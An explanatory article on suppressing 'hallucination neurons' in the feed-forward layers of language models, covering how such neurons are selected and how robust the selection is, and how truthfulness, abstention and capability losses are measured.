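# Suppressing neurons to make language models more truthful: what it gains and what it costs in fluency and capability

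## What does it mean to suppress a neuron, and what would count as success?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. These models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, confident statements that are false or unsupported. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong answers. Many remedies have the model look things up or compare several of its answers, without changing its internal computation. A more targeted approach is to change that computation by turning down the internal units that are most active when the model states a falsehood.

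Interest in that idea grew with *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and that scaling those neurons up or down changes how readily the model goes along with false premises and harmful requests. Whether turning them down makes a model more accurate, and how much fluency and capability it loses, depends a good deal on what one measures.

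### How a feed-forward layer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of some thousands of numbers), and a stack of layers, each with two blocks, updates this vector by adding to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the vector at any depth as the token's initial representation plus everything that the blocks below have added. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. The neurons discussed here are in the feed-forward block.

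Call the vector that enters this block x. In the gated design that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed, and that the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models use in one version or another, the block computes

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

h = W_down z

The three W's are matrices of numbers that training has fixed. W_gate and W_up have one row per neuron. Multiplying a row by x gives a single number, which is large when x points in the same direction as the row. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes strongly negative ones to nearly zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. So z holds one number for each neuron, its activation z_j. The last matrix turns these activations into h, the vector that the block adds to the running total. Written out column by column, that step is a plain sum:

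h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m

Here w_j is the j-th column of W_down. A neuron is one term in this sum, a fixed vector w_j times an activation z_j that depends on the input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the older ungated layer as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches certain inputs and w_j is the value that a match retrieves.

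An activation can be negative. If the gate row gives 2 for some token and the other row gives −1.5, the usual choice of σ turns 2 into about 1.76, so the activation is about −2.64 and the neuron subtracts 2.64 times its vector. In another context the same neuron may add its vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, treat this as a basic property of gated neurons. It makes the common view of a neuron as a switch for one idea rather misleading. Turning such a neuron down makes it add less of its vector in some contexts and subtract less in others.

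Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in all. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched the model for neurons that predict hallucination and ended up with fewer than a dozen.

### Suppression and its relatives

To suppress neuron j is to replace z_j with αz_j while the model runs, where the scaling factor α lies between 0 and 1. The block's output changes from h to

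h − (1 − α) z_j w_j

and every other term stays as it was. A factor of 0 deletes the neuron's contribution, 1 changes nothing, and anything above 1 amplifies. Gao and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 3. They also show that a neuron's share of its layer's output shrinks almost in proportion to α, because a single term is tiny beside the sum of thousands. That proportionality holds only within the layer. Later layers process the altered vector in non-linear ways, so halving an activation need not halve any behaviour.

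Researchers have several other ways to interfere with a neuron, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another. One alternative is to replace the activation with its average over a set of texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a reason to avoid zero, which is that nothing guarantees it is a neutral value for a component. Unlike zeroing, averaging preserves the information that is constant across the texts and deletes what varies, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

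*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a formula that shows how much this matters. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, and places every intervention on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. For example, an invented neuron might have an activation of 4 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3.5, removes exactly the part that distinguishes true from false. On the true statement, setting it to zero lands at −7, far outside the neuron's normal range for the pair, and even α = 0.5 lands at −3. Most of the activation that suppression removes from a neuron like this one is therefore unrelated to truth.

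In steering, a researcher adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's running vector to push its behaviour one way. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computes the steering vector in a common way, by averaging a block's outputs over responses that show the wanted trait and subtracting the average over responses that lack it. The researcher typically adds the same vector at every token. Suppressing a neuron, by contrast, has no effect at tokens where the neuron is silent and the largest effect where it is most active.

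Multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant α at every token gives exactly the same output as editing the weights once by multiplying the neuron's column of W_down by α. Cavus and colleagues describe their intervention both ways. The practical difference is that a researcher can switch a runtime factor off, or vary it from one request to the next, while an edit stays in the model. Edits can also change both the direction and the size of a neuron's contribution. The method of Sun and colleagues does this by adding a multiple of a steering vector to the neuron's column.

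Suppression is attractive because it needs no retraining and lets the operator adjust its strength through α. It also changes only a handful of neurons, so the model's other abilities may stay intact. But whoever applies it must be able to read and overwrite activations, or change the weights. Developers can do this, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but customers who reach a model only through a chat window cannot.

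### Right, wrong and declined

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer, for instance by saying that it does not know. Most confusion about "truthfulness" comes from combining these three outcomes into one number.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. After suppression, the same model gets 46 right and 24 wrong, and declines 30. The table scores both versions on common measures. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) gives the formulas for accuracy among attempted answers and for the F-score, which combines it with overall accuracy. The last row follows *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that also uses the term "hallucination rate" but divides wrong answers by the questions the model got wrong or declined, instead of by all questions.

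| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | right ÷ all | 50% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all | 40% | 24% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all | 10% | 30% |
| Truthfulness | (right + declined) ÷ all | 60% | 76% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| F-score | 2 × right ÷ (2 × right + 2 × wrong + declined) | 52.6% | 54.1% |
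| Hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 80% | 44.4% |

The hallucination rate has fallen by 40%, from 40 questions to 24, but accuracy has also fallen by 4 points. Both "more truthful" and "less accurate" correctly describe this change.

Real models differ in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in nearly 59%, because Llama declined far more often.

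Whether the suppressed model in the example is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and an error loses L points, a scheme that Kalai and colleagues discuss. The original model then scores 50 − 40L and the suppressed one 46 − 24L. The suppressed model is better when L exceeds 0.25, that is, when an error does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Almost anyone would accept that this is true for medical questions. For a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses, the original model is better.

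Declining more often proves little by itself, since a model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero. It matters which questions the model declines. If the original model had dropped 20 of its 90 answers at random, it would have lost about 11 right ones and 9 wrong ones, and its accuracy among attempted answers would have stayed at 55.6%. The rise to 65.7% therefore reflects some selection in what the model declined. The totals don't show whether suppression also turned a few wrong answers into right ones while spoiling others, and finding that out requires comparing the two versions question by question.

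The totals also don't show whether the model gave four fewer right answers because it lost knowledge or because it became less willing to answer. One way to find out is to tell the model that errors carry no penalty and that it should guess when unsure, which is one of the instructions Kalai and colleagues propose. If the score returns to 50, the model still had the knowledge.

Many evaluations cannot make these distinctions because of how they grade. Cavus and colleagues use an automatic judge that marks explicit refusals as incorrect, so a drop in their accuracy figure could mean more false answers or more honest refusals. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that grading by exact wording also counts a valid answer as an error if it is missing from the answer key, even though it is not a hallucination.

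### Truth about the world and loyalty to the text

Some measures treated as measures of truthfulness measure something else. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* separates errors of factuality, which conflict with what is known about the world, from errors of faithfulness, which conflict with the text or instructions in the prompt. Factuality and faithfulness usually go together, but when the supplied text is false, an answer can be faithful to it and factually wrong.

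One of the four tests in *H-Neurons* uses the part of a benchmark called FaithEval that gives the model fabricated information and asks it to answer questions on that basis. Gao and colleagues count following the fabricated text as over-compliance, their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety, so they treat a lower score as an improvement. But the score is accuracy against FaithEval's own answer key, which marks answers that follow the text as correct. A user who pastes in a revised price list or the plot of a novel wants the model to follow the text even where it contradicts what the model learned in training, so for that user a lower score is a defect. This seems a serious reason not to treat lower compliance on FaithEval as evidence of better factual accuracy.

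Fluency means grammatical, coherent text without needless repetition. Researchers measure it with human raters, a second model as judge, or perplexity, a number that rises when a model predicts a text less well. General capability covers the rest of what people use models for, such as reasoning, writing code and following instructions. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a model can still write smooth paragraphs after losing some of its skill at arithmetic, and a fluency score would not show the loss.

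### Two conditions at once

The claim that suppression makes a model more truthful without degrading it is really two claims, and both have to hold for the same model at the same scaling factor:

1. A named measure of truth improves. "Named" means that the researcher says before the test whether the target is accuracy, the hallucination rate, accuracy among attempted answers or something else.
2. No other measure that matters, including fluency, general capability and whichever truth measures were not the target, falls by more than a margin fixed in advance.

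The gain and the absence of harm must be shown at the same scaling factor, because a strong setting may produce the gain and a gentle one may avoid the harm, while no single setting does both. The margin is needed because some change in the scores is inevitable, though choosing its size is a separate problem. In the worked example, suppose the target is the hallucination rate, and ignore the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 questions. The intervention then passes if the researcher agreed to tolerate a 5-point loss in accuracy, and fails if the limit was 2 points. If accuracy had been the target, the intervention would have failed the first condition.

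Methods should also be compared at matched performance on other tasks. Sun and colleagues compare their weight edits with steering in this way and report an advantage of 9.8% in truthfulness over the strongest steering method. This is much more informative than comparing each method's best truthfulness score, but it doesn't show how much performance either method loses, since two methods can perform equally on other tasks and both do much worse than the untouched model.

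The second condition also matters for methods that don't intervene on neurons. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the model's internals alone, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. It reduced the number of both errors and correct answers on all four models they tested, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Gao and colleagues call a similar tension, between reducing hallucination and keeping the model helpful, a critical challenge for interventions on neurons, and write that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control".

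## How do researchers find the neurons to suppress?

Researchers have to pick the neurons to suppress from several hundred thousand. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) began this kind of search in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They searched BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, for the neurons behind single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and found about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When they picked the neurons with the highest activations, zeroing them cut the probability by only about 1.5%. High activation alone is therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter, and researchers looking for neurons tied to truth or falsehood have mostly used more elaborate measures.

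### Choosing the answers to compare

Gao and colleagues start with TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness so its answers can vary. They keep 1,000 questions that the model gets right all ten times, and 1,000 that it gets wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. They discard questions with mixed results because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

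GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marks the words that carry the factual claim. If a model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only "Sydney" counts as the answer, and the tokens before it count as filler. The researchers expect any neuron connected with the falsehood to be most active at "Sydney", because that is the word that makes the reply false.

The right and wrong answers in this design come from different questions, which is a weakness. The questions a model always gets wrong are presumably more obscure, so a neuron that is active for unfamiliar names could be mistaken for a hallucination neuron even if it doesn't contribute to the false answer. A later step, which uses the filler words as a contrast, reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

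### Measuring a neuron's contribution

Gao and colleagues next score each neuron at each token, using a measure called CETT (cumulative errors of tail truncation). Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) invented it in *ReLU² Wins* to find out how many neurons a model could skip to save computation. They added up the outputs of all the weak neurons in a layer and divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the layer's whole output. In Llama 2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%.

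Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time:

CETT_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h_j is the neuron's term z_j w_j in the layer's output h, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. As an example, take an invented layer with three neurons, whose output vectors have only two numbers each:

| Neuron | Activation z_j | Vector w_j | Contribution h_j | CETT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
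| A | 2 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | 1.2 |
| B | 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 0.8 |
| C | −1.5 | (2, 0) | (−3, 0) | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to h = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing each contribution's length by 5 gives the last column. Neuron B has the highest activation but not the highest score, because its vector is short. Gao and colleagues prefer CETT to raw activations for this reason.

The three scores in the example add up to 2.6 because A and C partly cancel, so they aren't literally fractions of the information flow, which is how Gao and colleagues describe CETT. C's score is positive even though C subtracts its vector, because a length has no sign. A high CETT means that a neuron changes the layer's output a lot, in either direction. CETT doesn't measure whether that change makes a false answer more likely.

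The choice of measure may not matter much for detecting hallucinations. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared CETT with a simpler measure, the output of the neuron's gate, in four models answering medical questions. They evaluated detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUROCs for the two measures were within 0.003 of each other in almost every case.

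### Fitting the classifier

For each response, Gao and colleagues average every neuron's CETT twice, once over the answer tokens and once over all the other tokens, so the 2,000 responses give 4,000 lists of scores. They label a list 1 if it comes from the answer tokens of a hallucinated response, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's formula swaps the labels of true and false answers, but its explanation and later use of positive weights only make sense with the labels given here.) In the hallucinated response "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the list for "Sydney" is labelled 1 and the list for the other words is labelled 0. This makes the method less likely to select a neuron that responds to obscure questions throughout a reply, because that neuron would also be active on the filler words. The method can still select a neuron that responds to obscure names only at the answer itself.

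They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight θ_j and turns the scores x_j into a probability of hallucination:

s = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + … , and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose only two neurons have nonzero weights after fitting, 200 for neuron A and −150 for neuron B. In one answer, their average CETTs are 0.02 and 0.01, so s = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the classifier's estimated probability of hallucination is 92%. In another answer, the averages are 0.005 and 0.02, so s = 1 − 3 = −2 and the probability is 12%. Both neurons help detect hallucinations, but only A counts as an H-Neuron because its weight is positive, meaning more activity goes with more hallucination.

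If someone halves A's activation while the model gives the first answer, A's CETT falls to about 0.01, s falls to 0.5, and the probability drops from 92% to 62%, even if the answer is just as false as before. A lower detector reading is therefore no evidence that suppression has worked, and researchers have to check the answers themselves.

### Why so few neurons remain

A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, but there are only 4,000 examples here, so an unrestricted fit could separate the two classes perfectly in many ways, most of them meaningless. Gao and colleagues therefore use L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds.

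The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero because reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.01 to 1, so weights that contribute little disappear. The more common L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights. The square of 0.01 is only 0.0001, so removing a small weight barely lowers the penalty, and almost every neuron keeps a nonzero weight. L1 also favours neurons with large CETT scores, unless the researcher rescales the scores first, because such neurons need only a small weight to make a difference. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the fit usually keeps only one, more or less arbitrarily, which makes the resulting list somewhat unstable.

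Some of the sparseness comes from the method, because an L1 fit generally keeps no more neurons than there are training examples. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all, so 4,000 examples limit the selection to under 0.9% of them, whatever the data. Gao and colleagues report selecting far fewer in this model, about 160 neurons (0.035%), but that number depends on how strong they made the L1 penalty.

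### How strong to make the penalty

The setting is usually given as C = 1/λ, where a larger C means a weaker penalty and a longer list of neurons. Gao and colleagues wanted C to be high enough to include the neurons that matter for hallucination but low enough to exclude those the model needs for language in general. They tried a range of values and chose the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

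Suppose one value of C gives 78% detection accuracy and leaves the suppressed model with 60% on TriviaQA, while another gives 80% and 55%. The researchers would choose the first because its two scores add up to 138, compared with 135 for the second. This is a sensible way to choose neurons for an intervention, but it means that the suppressed model does well on TriviaQA partly because the researchers passed over lists of neurons that scored lower. The criterion also protects only TriviaQA performance, so a list that damaged arithmetic or coding would score just as well if the model still answered the trivia questions correctly.

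Other researchers have set the penalty differently. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, chose C by detection performance alone, and Cavus and colleagues fixed it at 1. On TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues found 9 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 35 implied by the share that Gao and colleagues report for the same model. The two groups also labelled their data differently, so C may not explain the whole gap. Still, which neurons are identified as a model's H-Neurons depends partly on several decisions by the researcher.

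Some groups changed the selection rule. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons behind invented references in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 1.77 million feed-forward neurons. They combined an L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. This left 224 neurons for false titles, 78 for false author names and 30 for false DOIs, the identifiers of published papers. When they shuffled the labels as a check, no neuron passed.

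Vankadaru and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by how well each one alone separates hallucinated from correct answers. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) rank them by the difference between their average values in the two groups, multiplied by the length of w_j. Both teams measure the neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so nobody needs to mark the answer tokens. Both rankings ignore the direction of the difference. They work well enough for detection, but they can include neurons that are more active before correct answers, which should not be suppressed.

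### How well the selected neurons detect hallucination

Gao and colleagues trained their classifiers only on TriviaQA, then tested them on single answers to new questions. These questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general questions from the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers each classifier classified correctly, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

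| Model | Neurons selected, per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
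| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On real questions, the selected neurons predicted false answers better than the random ones in every model, by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 points on the other two sets. Cavus and colleagues, who trained a separate classifier for each dataset, confirmed that a handful of neurons can be enough. With 9 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, they reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA but only 0.628 on NQ-Open. So a few neurons do carry information about whether an answer is false, at least for factual questions of this kind. Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer between fields as different as law, finance and computer code.

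The hallucination signal evidently isn't confined to the selected neurons. Half of the test answers are hallucinated, so guessing would score 50%, but the random neurons score up to 68.4% on TriviaQA.

The results on invented entities are harder to interpret. These questions have no true answer, so the only acceptable response is to decline or point out the problem, and a classifier may do well just by distinguishing refusals from answers. Perhaps this is why random neurons already reach 80.9% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons do worse than random ones, at 43.1% against 50.6%, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that H-Neurons outperform random neurons in all models and settings. The selected set for this model has only about nine neurons, so unusual responses to invented names in one or two of them might be enough to lower the score this much.

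A classifier that is right 78.4% of the time misjudges more than one answer in five. In some of those cases the H-Neurons are active even though the answer is true, so suppressing them will also alter the model's computation when it answers correctly.

### Do the neurons come from instruction tuning?

Developers first train a base model to continue text (pre-training), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. If H-Neurons appeared only in the later stage, developers might avoid them by changing that stage. Gao and colleagues used two tests to find out when H-Neurons appear.

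They first applied the classifiers fitted to the tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. Base models only continue text, so to get short answers they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the output at the first line break. All six classifiers performed better than chance on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86 for the two Mistral models.

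The other test compares each neuron's weights before and after instruction tuning. Gao and colleagues ranked all neurons by how much the direction of their weights changed, from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest. Randomly chosen neurons would average about 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models and about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, where they were among the neurons that tuning changed least.

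The transfer of the classifiers seems to be the better evidence. An average rank of 0.58 is only a slight tendency, even if statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active. Together, the two tests make a good case that the signal exists before instruction tuning, but because neither involves suppressing neurons in a base model, they don't show that these neurons already influenced its answers. If the neurons date from pre-training, they formed while the model was learning language and facts in general, so producing falsehoods is less likely to be all they do.

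### Searching for neurons that support true answers

Researchers can also look for the opposite kind of neuron, one that makes a true answer more likely. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched for these in both the attention and feed-forward blocks of six open-weight models. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model sees each question with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order, and has to reply with a letter. Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, reasoning that a model that can't tell the two answers apart has no truth signal to find.

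Their measure is integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues had used for single facts. It estimates how much a neuron contributes to the probability of a particular output:

attribution = (a − a₀) × average slope

Here a is the neuron's activation, a₀ is its activation on a neutral baseline input, and the slope is how fast the output's probability changes with the activation. Li and colleagues average the slope over 20 steps between a₀ and a. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 and the slope for the true option averages 0.075. Its attribution is 2 × 0.075 = 0.15, so the neuron accounts for about 15 percentage points of that option's probability.

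They compute this for both the true and the false option, then subtract the false option's value from the true option's. If the same neuron lowers the false option by 10 points, its difference is 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25. The subtraction screens out neurons that just make the model more likely to reply with a letter. Such a neuron might raise both options by 10 points, and its difference would be zero.

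From these differences, Li and colleagues select the neurons whose scores exceed a set percentage of an example's highest score in at least 40% of the examples. They select neurons using one half of the data and use the other half to test whether each neuron's average difference is really above zero. Then they set the selected neurons to zero and measure accuracy again on TruthfulQA, on a version of TriviaQA with two options per question, and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each.

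| Model | Neurons set to zero | TruthfulQA, % | TriviaQA, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
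| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Zeroing the selected neurons lowered TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models, while zeroing the same number of random neurons changed it by less than a point. The selected neurons clearly matter for this task, but it is less clear how much, because Li and colleagues set the percentage threshold by hand for each model. They started at 20% and adjusted it until performance changed noticeably while the model could still follow instructions, ending with values from 1% to 25%. A drop in accuracy is therefore partly built into their selection method, much as preserved TriviaQA performance is built into that of Gao and colleagues.

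Li and colleagues take the losses on TriviaQA and MMLU as a sign that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. General damage to the model would explain the losses about as well, and they report no comparison with random neurons on these two tests. The most worrying case is OLMo-2-7B, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA was at the level of guessing from the start and so had little room to fall. Setting 655 neurons to zero left its TriviaQA score almost unchanged but lowered its MMLU score from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. If these neurons encoded truthfulness in general, the TriviaQA score should have fallen as well. More likely, some of them help the model handle questions with four options or follow MMLU's instructions.

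## Are these the neurons behind false answers, or a sample of many?

Three claims about H-Neurons are easy to confuse. The weakest is that they predict hallucination, meaning that their activity differs between false and true answers. A stronger claim is that they influence it, meaning that changing their activity changes how often the model answers falsely. The strongest is that hallucination is located in them, meaning that few other neurons influence it as much.

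The detection scores are evidence only that these neurons predict false answers. For suppression to work, the neurons must also influence those answers, and turning down a handful can remove most of the behaviour only if most of that influence is located in them. Gao and colleagues tuned their penalty to capture the neurons that matter and leave out the rest, which suggests that they were trying to locate the behaviour.

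How well a neuron predicts a property is a poor guide to how much it influences a model's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed this for grammatical properties such as tense and number. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the neurons of two multilingual models in three ways. Two rankings came from classifiers, and the third used the difference between a neuron's average values for, for example, singular and plural words. The third ranking was not the best for predicting the property, but changing its top neurons affected the model's predictions more. In some cases, a classifier using a deliberately bad list of neurons even predicted the property better than another classifier using its best list. A high detection score can therefore come from a good classifier with a mediocre list of neurons.

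### Why the fit keeps one of two similar neurons

If two hypothetical neurons, P and Q, had identical CETT scores in every answer, a classifier with a weight of 100 on P would make the same predictions as one with 100 on Q, or with 50 on each. The L1 penalty would be 100λ in all three cases. If Q's scores were 1% higher, a weight of about 99 on Q would have the same effect as 100 on P, so the penalty would be lowest with all the weight on Q and none on P. The reverse would be true if P's scores were 1% higher. Another sample of questions could easily reverse such a small difference, and a different neuron would then appear on the list.

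L2 penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 10,000 for one weight of 100 but 5,000 for two weights of 50. An L2 fit therefore divides the weight almost evenly among similar neurons. In a group of a hundred, each would get about a hundredth of the weight, and perhaps none would stand out. If the L1 and L2 fits rank quite different neurons at the top, that suggests such groups exist.

Whether the L1 fit chooses P or Q matters much more for suppression than for detection. Suppose only Q makes the false answer more likely, and P merely rises and falls with Q. If the fit chooses P, the classifier works well, but setting P to zero doesn't change the answer. If both neurons instead contribute equally to the false answer, setting P to zero removes only half of their effect. The detection score is the same in both cases.

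### Five checks on the selected neurons

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for studies that claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons:

1. **Correlation.** For each selected neuron, find the unselected neuron whose scores correlate with it most strongly, and count the correlations above 0.7.
2. **Resampling.** Redraw the training answers at random at least five times, repeat the selection, and compare the lists.
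3. **Change of penalty.** Refit the classifier with L2 and count how many of the selected neurons are still at the top.
4. **Control intervention.** Scale the selected neurons, then do the same to random neurons from the same layers.
5. **Overlap.** Repeat the selection on other datasets and models, and count the neurons that recur.

They applied the protocol to Gemma 3 4B and to MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection still worked in both, and worked best on BioASQ's biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.974 for Gemma and 0.955 for MedGemma. MedGemma's AUROC was 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.612 on NQ-Open, somewhat lower than Gemma's.

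The first three checks, run on Gemma, had much worse results. The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled lists | Share also at the top with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

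The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 0.47 means that two lists of ten share six or seven. Cavus and colleagues suggest that a convincing set should have an overlap of at least 0.7, at least 50% agreement between L1 and L2, and no more than about 30% of its neurons with a close partner outside the set. These thresholds are rules of thumb. All nine results in the table miss them, though BioASQ comes close on resampling.

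The correlation check is the least informative of the three. It has no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which may have close partners just as often. A correlation of 0.7 also means that two neurons share only about half their variation, and that shared part may not be what predicts falsehoods. The disagreement between L1 and L2 is more serious. The resampling result shows that the method finds something real, though not a unique set, because two random lists of ten out of 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one.

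Comparing datasets leads to much the same conclusion. The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared on all three. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is perhaps the best candidate for a special role, since it was on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues have not yet suppressed it on its own.

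A classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets were entirely different. Two sets that share no neurons can evidently both detect false biomedical answers, so it is hard to argue that either set is the signal's only location.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a similar spread in the model's running vector, whose individual numbers are a different kind of unit from feed-forward neurons. When they ranked these units with an L1 fit on five overlapping portions of the data, only 4 of the top 20 appeared every time. The best 200 units gave an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.950 for all 3,584 to 4,096 units and 0.840 for 100 random ones.

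How far a signal spreads may also depend on the model. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) traced a different ability to a single attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) in every model it tested. Two Qwen models had equally good heads, but narrowing the search to one unit within the head gave opposite results in the two models.

Lee and colleagues point out that a few neurons could cause hallucinations even if many neurons predict them. Many later neurons would reflect the activity of those few, and so predict hallucinations without influencing them. This is a fair defence of the idea that a small causal group exists, but it doesn't support using an L1 fit to find it. The fit selects neurons for how well they predict hallucinations, so it doesn't particularly favour the causal neurons over the many that reflect their activity.

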